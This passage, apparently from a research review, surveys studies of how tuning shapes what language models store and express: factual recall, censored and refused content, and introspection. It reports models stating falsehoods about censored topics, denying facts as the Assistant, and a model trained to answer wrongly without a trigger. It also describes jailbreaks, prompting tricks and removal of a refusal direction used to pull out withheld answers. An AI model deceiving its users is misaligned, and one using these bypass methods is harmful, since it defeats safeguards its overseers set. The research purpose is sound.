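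The storage test may also count some guessed facts as stored. The passages averaged 116 words, and a passage about a Manchester club in the early 1990s narrows down the possible bands. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed guessable from the passage, but a hint that lets a model guess is hard to distinguish from a cue that brings back a stored fact.

A probe and a passage could mislead in different ways, so finding a gap with both is reassuring. The sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable because Gekhman and colleagues used smaller models and a narrower range of questions.

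### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how well known a fact was. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Large models therefore seem to store most of these rare facts, but users are much less likely to get them when they ask than they are to get popular ones.

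Page views only approximate how often a fact appeared in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead counted how often each person, place or other subject appeared in OLMo 2's public training text. On four-option questions, the tuned model with 7 billion weights was right 86.5% of the time about frequent subjects and 53.6% about those that appeared only once. The 32-billion-weight version scored 92.2% and 68.2%.

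Ye and colleagues also report that a probe of the smaller model scored 84% for the subjects that appeared once, and take this as a sign that the model stores facts it doesn't express. This is weak evidence, because the probe measures how well hidden states separate correct cases from incorrect ones, and a state can indicate that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. The researchers also caution that the probe's score and the model's accuracy aren't directly comparable.

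GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its stored facts when the questions reversed the order of the source text, such as by giving the club and asking for the band. It recalled 74% of them in that direction, compared with 82.9% in the original direction.

Earlier researchers often suggested that this difference arises because models learn a fact in only one direction. But when Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models evidently store something that links the club to the band, even when they can't produce the band's name. Choosing from a list is easier, though, and a model can sometimes do it by eliminating the other options.

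The wording of the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. By contrast, the small models that Jang and colleagues trained could fail completely when a request ended in a colon instead of "is". Finished assistants seem to have learned to handle ordinary rewording, but not to recall every fact equally well regardless of which part of it the question gives.

### Thinking as a means of recall

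Thinking helps a model recall facts even when the question requires no reasoning. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without it, but at most about 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. It helped most where recall without thinking was worst. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking cut the difference between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

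Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on 1,000 difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation itself. The gain levelled off at around 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

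The content of the thinking also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model gave the wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers took the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model again named Birendra, but it failed when given filler of the same length. Across the tests, these short lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Related facts seem to make the missing one easier to recall, much as the original passage does in Calderon and colleagues' storage test.

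This also means a false fact can mislead the model. On the same set of difficult questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the model's thinking were true, but 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because models make more mistakes on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

Thinking supports part of the access view, because post-training can teach it and users don't have to write a special prompt. But it takes extra time and computation, and Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models and found that, by default, they didn't think in the way that is best for recall on factual questions, although further training could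 improve this.

### Training a model to recall

Post-training can also improve direct recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models answered factual questions without reasoning first and were rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training.

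On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The average relative improvement across models and test sets was about 27%. Learning the expected answer format doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since supervised tuning should have taught that too but left Llama's accuracy at 29.5%.

To find out which facts the training had recovered, Yang and colleagues looked at questions that the models had originally got wrong. They counted how often the correct answer appeared among 128 answers sampled before training.

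| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

After training, the models often did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the same facts. The training therefore mostly raised the probability of answers that the models could already produce, as the reweighting formula describes.

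This is strong evidence that post-training can give users better access to stored facts, including facts the training never covered. It also shows that ordinary tuning had left these models with incomplete access. But the method gave no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models started at about 4% to 5%, perhaps because they produced too few correct answers for the training to reward.

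### Tuned models compared with their base versions

Neither *Inside-Out* nor Calderon and colleagues' study compares tuned models with their base versions. The gaps they found show that tuned models don't give users everything they store, but tuning may not have caused those gaps, since the base models might give even less.

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B in a competition to extract facts from models, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. Khalil and Mourad's best system gave the base version a few completed sentences and one unfinished one, sampled 64 or more continuations, and kept answers that recurred. It scored 0.684 out of 1, while their best system for the tuned version, which used chat prompts, scored 0.568.

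Those two systems differed in more than the model. When Khalil and Mourad used the same sentence-completion system for both versions, the loss from tuning was smaller and varied between models. The table's last two columns come from a separate test of 100 questions about area. They show the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in a small number of samples.

| Model | Loss in overall score after tuning | Right answer appeared, base | Right answer appeared, tuned |
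|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

Khalil and Mourad's test can't establish their conclusion that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts. Chen and colleagues, whose medically tuned model lost accuracy on TriviaQA, distinguish three possible causes of such a loss. The fact may be gone, the model may be unable to produce a fact that it can still recognise, or it may give the answer in a form that the marking rejects. The third is unlikely in Khalil and Mourad's test, because the marking accepted any figure within 5% of the right one. Deliberate withholding is also unlikely for a fact like the area of a lake. The first two causes remain possible, and the Volvo example shows that a model can fail to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts and still rank it first.

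The near-zero losses for two of the models show that tuning needn't damage recall much. The comparison also favours base models, because both versions are given several examples and then a sentence to complete, whereas an ordinary user would type a question. The older *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) also used many examples, and found that tuned models gave fewer facts than their base versions in almost all cases.

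Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, got the opposite result with questions that require a list of three to ten facts, such as which of a singer's songs received a certain nomination. They gave the base models worked examples and the tuned models only a request. The table gives scores out of 100 for simple lists, and both missing and false items lower the score.

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, without thinking | Tuned, with thinking |
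|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.6 | 22.0 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.2 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 12.0 | 18.5 | 24.4 |

Better formatting can't fully explain the higher scores after tuning. The tuned Qwen 3.5 35B scored higher than its base model even though it put fewer of its simple lists in the required form (37.0% compared with 49.8%). But Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran put the base models' prompts in a minimal chat template, which may have made it harder for those models to produce what they stored.

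Two other studies favour the tuned models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of population statistics and found that tuned models did at least as well as their base versions in every model family, despite losses on some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models beat their base counterparts at recalling structured knowledge.

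The restriction view predicts that a tuned model will give users no more knowledge than a well-prompted base model. Khalil and Mourad's results fit this prediction, while the *ListQA* results count against it unless better prompts for the base model would close the gap. None of these comparisons separates storage from recall as carefully as Calderon and colleagues' tests do. Running those tests on base and tuned versions of the same model would show whether tuning changes how much the model stores, how much of it users can get, or both.

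## What becomes of content the model has been trained not to give

Developers deliberately train models to withhold some answers. Researchers have tested whether models still store these answers by looking for them in hidden states and in what the models write under unusual conditions.

### Reading refused answers from a harmless sentence

Shrivastava and Holtzman used jailbreaks to get numbers that three small tuned models often refused to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share with a criminal record. Then they gave each model a neutral sentence saying only that a document described the occupation, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the sentence. They fitted a linear probe on these hidden states to predict the numbers the model had given under the jailbreak. They did the same for countries, political leaders and invented people.

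In Gemma 2 9B, the probe's predictions for cases not used to fit it often correlated with the model's answers at around 0.7, and sometimes above 0.9. Correlations were lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. The neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ or crime, so the model seems to represent something related to these answers whenever it processes text about an occupation.

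On many questions, probes fitted to the base models' hidden states and answers, when applied to the tuned models, predicted their jailbroken answers about as well as the tuned models' own probes did. This suggests that tuning left the information in roughly the same form. The base models' probes often failed to transfer for political leaders and invented people, but in many of these cases the tuned models' own probes had also done badly.

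To test whether the models use this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman had them compare up to 15,000 random pairs per question, for example by choosing which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. They then gave each item a score s that fitted the choices as well as possible under the rule

P(the model picks i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

For Gemma 2 9B, the ranking of occupations by these scores correlated above 0.7 with the probe's ranking, both for IQ and for the percentage of women. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the information when it makes judgements. But they didn't test whether changing the hidden states changed the judgements, and they needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't show that refused content affects the advice a user gets in an ordinary chat.

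Some of the content was also rarely or never refused. Gemma 2 9B declined only 10% of the questions about the percentage of women in an occupation and none of those about yearly income, compared with an average refusal rate of 63% across all models and questions.

More seriously, many of these questions have no known right answer. The probe is judged against the number the model gave under the jailbreak, so a high correlation shows only that this number was predictable. The model may have made it up on the spot. Probes fitted to hidden states from the jailbreak prompts usually predicted the answers better than probes fitted to those from the neutral sentence, so the jailbreak may have contributed to the answer. Even an invented number could be predictable, because a model that loosely associates some jobs with more prestige could turn that association into an IQ for each job, and a probe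 could detect the same association. In these cases, tuning may leave intact an association rather than a stored fact.

### Telling a hidden answer from an erased one

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among decoys, and investigators look for a stronger reaction to it. In Dingeto's version, the model reads a multiple-choice question and its options. Dingeto first takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes

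w = average of (h_correct − average h_wrong),

where h is the hidden state at the end of an option. For a new question, the option whose hidden state points furthest along w counts as the one the model recognises. On four-option questions, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Dingeto trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question it could answer, the method still picked the right option 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions the model didn't know the answer to. The method was right 93% and 90% of the time on two versions that other researchers had trained to hide or block knowledge.

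The results were very different after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. On questions about hazardous subjects, the method's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. Training a model to forget an answer can therefore leave different traces from training it to withhold one. Unlearning also affected other subjects, as when a run aimed only at cybersecurity lowered the method's accuracy in biology from 91% to 68%.

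There is also causal evidence that the model uses this direction. When Dingeto added w to the hidden states of a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

A low reading doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, since brief further training can restore some of it, as Dingeto acknowledges. Training can also teach a model to evade the method. Because researchers trained these models to conceal or forget knowledge, the experiments show what such training can do, but not whether a commercial assistant trained to refuse conceals its knowledge or forgets it.

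### Models that developers trained to censor

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open models released by Chinese developers. These models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. But the same model occasionally answers the same question truthfully, with details it could hardly have guessed, which is the main sign that it stores the facts.

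The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 such topics, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, supplied more than 1,500 reference facts, which a different model checked. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty and recorded which facts the answer stated or contradicted.

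Among other methods, Casademunt and colleagues tried general honesty training, using examples of an assistant answering honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admitting to an earlier deception. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects. In the table, a fact counts as stated if more of the model's ten answers got it right than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

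| Model | Honesty score | Facts stated | Facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 68.8% | 22.2% |
| With honesty training | 52.0 | 77.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| With honesty training | 40.2 | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 | 97.8% | 0.8% |

The honesty examples couldn't have taught the smaller model who was at Tiananmen Square, so its rise from 26.5% to 73.2% is strong evidence that a released model can store a lot of information that it rarely gives.

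It is less clear that honesty made the difference, because training on ordinary instruction data also made the models more truthful, as did filling the prompt with unrelated conversation. These methods may work by disrupting the censorship, which seems to depend partly on a sensitive question coming at the start of a chat. Another effective method was to have a different speaker, described as unbiased, give the answer. This fits the character view, which predicts that another character may give what the Assistant withholds.

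Prompting alone also worked on much larger models. The best prompting method raised the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1 stated across ten answers from 26% to 92%. No method removed all the falsehoods. At best, 5.6% of DeepSeek-R1's answers still contradicted a reference fact, though even GPT-4.1 mini, the source of those facts, contradicted them in 3.9% of its answers.

The censored models were also good at recognising their own false answers when the researchers presented them as another model's work. On a test that left out answers that were hard to label, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on true and false answers) of 86.3%, and Qwen3-VL-8B had 83.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% and 96.3% on the same answers. But when the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, it scored only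 34.4%. So a model may use a fact to judge an answer presented as another model's, even if it denies that fact when answering as the Assistant.

The researchers chose the questions because they produced falsehoods, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models mislead people in general. They also didn't test the base models. Some of the slant could come from pre-training, since a model trained on many official accounts will tend to reproduce them. Unrelated training easily weakened the censorship, which suggests that much of it came from post-training but doesn't show how much.

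### Withholding without refusing

The same model can give a fact in one language and withhold it in another. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked nine open models politically sensitive questions. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions in English accurately and in detail. It refused three of 16 in Chinese, including one on Tiananmen, although its English answers show that it had stored the facts.

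Counting refusals can also miss most of the restriction. Qwen3-8B refused four of the 16 Chinese questions, while the two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But when an AI judge rated how closely the answers followed the official line, the older model scored 4.83 out of 5 and both newer models scored 5. The samples are small and there was only one judge. If the pattern holds, though, users of the newer models are worse off in one respect, because users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing.

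Frank also tested whether the restriction can be separated from the facts. In four models, Frank took the direction that distinguishes sensitive political questions from similar harmless ones and subtracted a scaled version of the hidden state's component along it. Frank reports that this removes the censorship and produces accurate answers in three of the models. The improvement in accuracy was small, though, with human raters judging 15 of 32 answers accurate before the change and 17 afterwards.

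The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but didn't give the facts. For instance, it answered questions about Tiananmen by describing Pearl Harbor. Of its 96 answers, 1% were accurate and 39% described the wrong event. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the restriction.

This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely. Frank used values from 2 to 20 on this model, which push the hidden state the opposite way and could themselves cause factual errors. However, doing the same with a direction for refusing harmful requests didn't make the model give any wrong events. If Frank is right, not every model keeps the content intact behind a barrier that can be removed.

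Frank warns that a probe's perfect accuracy may not show what a model represents. The probe separated sensitive questions from harmless ones perfectly in all nine models, but it did equally well when Frank shuffled the labels, because it had only 48 prompts to separate and 4,096 numbers for each. Tests on topics left out of the fitting showed that the models do represent sensitivity as a general property, but a model can recognise a question as sensitive without knowing the answer.

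### Neutral answers on politics

Developers also train models to avoid taking sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters. Tam measured where each sentence fell along a direction in the tuned model's hidden states that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The direction was fitted to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

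The tuned model's scores ran only from −0.011 to 0.388, while the base model's ran from −0.5 to 1.253. The tuned model's text was also more uniform. When completing a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model wrote in the foundation's own voice, while the tuned model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Ferrando and colleagues used to find signals for known and unknown names, and identified five features that responded to partisan policy arguments. These features were active on some of the 84 sentences in the base model, but all five were at zero on every sentence in the tuned model. The tuned model also used fewer features overall, with 244 active at least once, compared with 706 in the base model.

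Tam also strengthened individual features while the models wrote. When the feature was for attacks on President Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, but it called them a moral imperative when the feature was for progressive advocacy. The tuned model described the programmes neutrally in both cases. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan content in place but cut its connection to the output.

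The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is better than for the first. Tam fitted the direction to the tuned model only, and acknowledges that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. Adding a given vector to a hidden state changes its score by a fixed amount in any model, so the fact that steering moved both models' scores equally doesn't show that the tuned model's representation still responds, as Tam suggests. Earlier work on the tuned model provides better evidence that partisan content survives, because strengthening the whole direction produced partisan text. That result also means that the connection isn't completely cut. Both studies cover only one model.

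This also may not restrict users much. On abortion, the base model argued for access, while the tuned model gave arguments for and against. Someone who wants to know what each side thinks gets more from the tuned model. Tuning suppressed the tendency to take whichever side the opening words suggested. Tam didn't test whether the tuned model would argue for one side if a user asked it to.

### Refusals before tuning

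Base models can refuse harmful requests before any instruction tuning. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three base models. Llama 3 8B refused 48.0% of them, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35.2% and Mistral 7B refused 15.6%. Each model had a small set of neurons, less than 1% of the total, without which it almost never refused.

These sets changed gradually as the researchers tuned Llama 3 8B for safety, so tuning changed how the model produces refusals. But separate searches of the same checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26%. A model may have many such sets, and none of them is the only refusal mechanism.

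A base model's refusals can also depend on trivial details. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of each reply from the base version of Olmo 3 7B. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Two other openings differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model wrote harmful content in response to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one and 42.4% with the other.

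The researchers compared the model's hidden states with those it produced when reading its training documents. After the apologetic opening, the model's hidden states became more like those it produced when reading refusals. This fits Janus's account of base models as simulators.

Developers can also put restrictions into pre-training deliberately. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model, but only 2.9% and 1.0% against two versions whose pre-training included safety reflections. None of these models had undergone supervised tuning.

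These results make it harder to establish that tuning is what restricts a model's answers. A tuned model that refuses 90% of harmful requests may have started from a base model that refused half of them, so the drop in what users can get is smaller than it appears. Tuning may strengthen a tendency to refuse that the base model already had, but it also seems to rebuild that tendency to some extent, since the refusal direction transfers poorly from base to tuned models.

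### What else the training changes

Tuning does restrict what a model says about subjects that developers target. The strongest evidence is GLM-Z1's English answers and the facts that Qwen3-VL-8B gave after unrelated training, because in both cases the model produced information it normally withheld. But researchers chose these subjects because they expected to find something withheld, so we can't infer from them how tuning affects answers about bands or tax forms.

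The restriction can be narrow even within one subject. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety-trained models suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like tests for bias, but still show them on tasks that don't. Its comparison with models that lack such training relies largely on Grok 4.1, which has also been tuned as an assistant, so the comparison can't show what tuning changed.

Two comparisons of base and tuned models suggest changes that are hard to describe as restriction. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that, for four of five models, hints in the prompt changed the tuned version's answers far more often than the base version's. The base models already had a direction related to this bias, but tuning made it three to five times stronger and gave it control over the answers. The paper acknowledges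 that this may reflect a general increase in sensitivity to instructions. That increase would still be an addition, and one we should expect on the access view.

The other comparison suggests that training a model to avoid a subject can change how it interprets the prompt. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 9,232 prompts that varied in how openly they raised racial stereotypes. Tuned models showed more bias on indirect prompts than on open ones, and this gap was much larger than in base models. The paper attributes the gap to tuned models being less likely to represent race internally when a prompt leaves it ambiguous, so they don't recognize the stereotype. Steering the models to represent race more strongly reduced the bias.

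## Whether a tuned model can report on and direct its own internal states

Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model whether its last answer had been inaccurate, and its replies were less reliable than guesses. Questions about the model itself are the hardest test of whether tuning gives users usable access to what a model knows. The training text contains the answer to the Boardwalk question, but it doesn't describe a particular model's hidden states at a particular moment, so a model can't report on those states by recalling what people have written. It can still produce a fluent answer, because the web has many accounts by people of their own thoughts and many stories about machines that describe theirs.

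To tell a real report from an imitation, a researcher has to know what is in the model's hidden states and check whether the report changes when those states change. The researcher also has to check the states after instructing a model to change them, because the model can say it is thinking about aquariums whatever its states contain.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by putting known content into the states of Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average state for the same request about other words, and then steered the model with a multiple of the result.

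The model read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on some trials, and it had to answer whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, it had to say yes, name the concept, and claim to detect it before writing the word. The claim had to come first because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

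At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so the injections weren't simply pushing it towards "yes".

In some failures, the injected concept affected the model's output even though the model did not report detecting it. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

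This ability is far from usable because it is unreliable and depends on a prompt that explains the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

Post-training made a large difference. The base models often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and none did better with an injection than without one. Among some older Claude models, variants trained to refuse less did better than the production versions, though other such variants had many false alarms.

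### What preference training adds

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to open models, so a model can be compared at different training stages. The tuned Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in about 38% of injection trials, averaged over 500 concepts, and in none of the trials without an injection. The base version reported one in 42.3% of trials without an injection and, at every strength but the highest, in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection. At those strengths, its answers could not be used to tell whether an injection had taken place.

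The chat template can't explain this difference. When the researchers gave the tuned model the conversation as plain text, it detected fewer injections but still had no false alarms. Its detection became unreliable when they rewrote the conversation as a story about an AI, which fits the idea that the ability belongs mostly to the Assistant persona.

The researchers then tested each released checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model often reported injections when there were none, and supervised tuning didn't reduce these false alarms. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, while the model still detected some real injections.

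To find out which part of DPO mattered, they trained the supervised checkpoint in several short runs on the same 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the model answered yes less often when there was something to detect than when there was nothing.

| Training added to the supervised checkpoint | Detection minus false alarms |
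|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Another method that contrasts good and bad answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone wasn't enough, and neither was a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The subject of the answers mattered much less. Training only on multilingual pairs gave a difference of 14.9 points, about the same as training on every subject, so the model didn't need training examples about injected thoughts.

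Much of the improvement may come from learning when to answer no. The share of injections that the model both reported and named rose from 1.7% to only 7.0% with standard DPO, and to 4.6% with supervised training on the preferred answers. But the supervised model did not usually answer no when there was no injection, so its yes answers were not informative.

The researchers don't know why contrast has this effect. DPO can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, because when they applied it directly to Gemma's base model, the best version reached a difference of 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the official tuned model.

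### From a disturbance to a "yes"

To trace how Gemma detects an injection, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate a model's feed-forward blocks with more interpretable features. They found a circuit with two parts.

The later part consists of "gate" features, which push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. The earlier part consists of hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", found mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to disturbances in a particular direction. Some respond to a subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections.

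An injected concept activates some of the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. This weakens the push towards "No", so the model can answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers held the 200 strongest gates at their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injection-level activity in trials without an injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect, so the vectors don't work simply by activating a "Yes" feature.

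Naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the model. The researchers sometimes started the model's reply with a sentence saying that it had detected a thought about something. The model then named the right concept 57.7% of the time, or 46.2% with the gates held at normal. A model can therefore name a concept that it would deny detecting.

The main gate feature responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, so post-training seems to have built at least part of this circuit. That is hard to reconcile with the view that tuning only filters outputs.

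The learned tendency to refuse also makes these reports less frequent. Removing it raised Gemma's detection rate at a weaker injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Post-training thus both creates this form of access and suppresses it. Preference training makes the model's "yes" answers informative, but other parts of post-training seem to teach it to deny having anything to report. Results from further preference training support this explanation. When the researchers rewarded answers that affirmed some functional counterpart to human internal states over answers that denied it, detection improved in all five models they tested. Rewarding an emotional style mostly produced false alarms.

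Training directly on the task helps even more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is added to Gemma's states on every run. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and correct naming by 54.7, without adding false alarms. Because the vector carries no information about the new concepts, the ability to detect and name them must already have been in the model. The paper also cites Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections, although this weakened the models' refusals.

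### Whether an alarm counts as self-knowledge

A model can detect a change in its internal state without identifying what changed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple."

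When the model guessed wrong, it mostly gave common, concrete words. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and work out what it is by other means.

Injection also led Qwen to make claims that couldn't be true. At one layer and strength, it said in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so some detection remains after allowing for false claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

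In small models, this kind of bias may explain the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measures how far an injection shifts a model's preference for "Yes" over "No", and finds that a general shift towards "Yes" fully accounts for the apparent detection. The paper acknowledges that this may not apply to models as large as Claude Opus 4.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my hidden states" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject, but nobody altered its hidden states.

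Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had done reasonably well on the original test but often labelled these new trials as injected thoughts. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues compare such a detector to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the states exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be accurate without representing anything about the states' content.

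A task with more than two answers avoids the bias towards "Yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three tuned models ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked the models for its position. Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position | False alarms |
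|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

These figures come from concepts that each model had located well in earlier tests, so accuracy on typical concepts would be lower. But accuracy fell below chance with random vectors of the same size, which is evidence against the idea that the models detect only how large a disturbance is.

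Zou and colleagues also found that, similar to Gemma's circuit, one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers combined the earlier group's outputs from one trial with the later heads' outputs from a trial where the injection was in a different place, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' trial. But when they restored the earlier group to its normal state, the model mostly stopped reporting any position.

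Some researchers argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states as such. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison that would score reports against sham injections, random disturbances of equal impact, and an observer that sees only the text.

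For a user, the definition matters less than what the model can report. A user might want to know whether the model answered "Oasis" because it had stored the fact or because they had suggested it. Detecting a vector a researcher has added doesn't answer that question, and ordinary conversations don't contain one. Concept injection is good evidence that some reports depend on hidden states, but weak evidence that models can report their beliefs or reasons.

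### Reports of learned preferences

A model's own preferences are closer to what a user might ask about. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of invented characters. One model learned, for instance, how Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines. Each character valued an object x by adding up its five attributes, such as price and noise:

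U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each attribute is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers drew the weights p at random and never stated them. The model saw only pairs of objects and the character's choice. Afterwards, in a separate conversation, they asked the model for the weights. Common sense about washing machines couldn't supply them, and the model couldn't read them off its own earlier choices.

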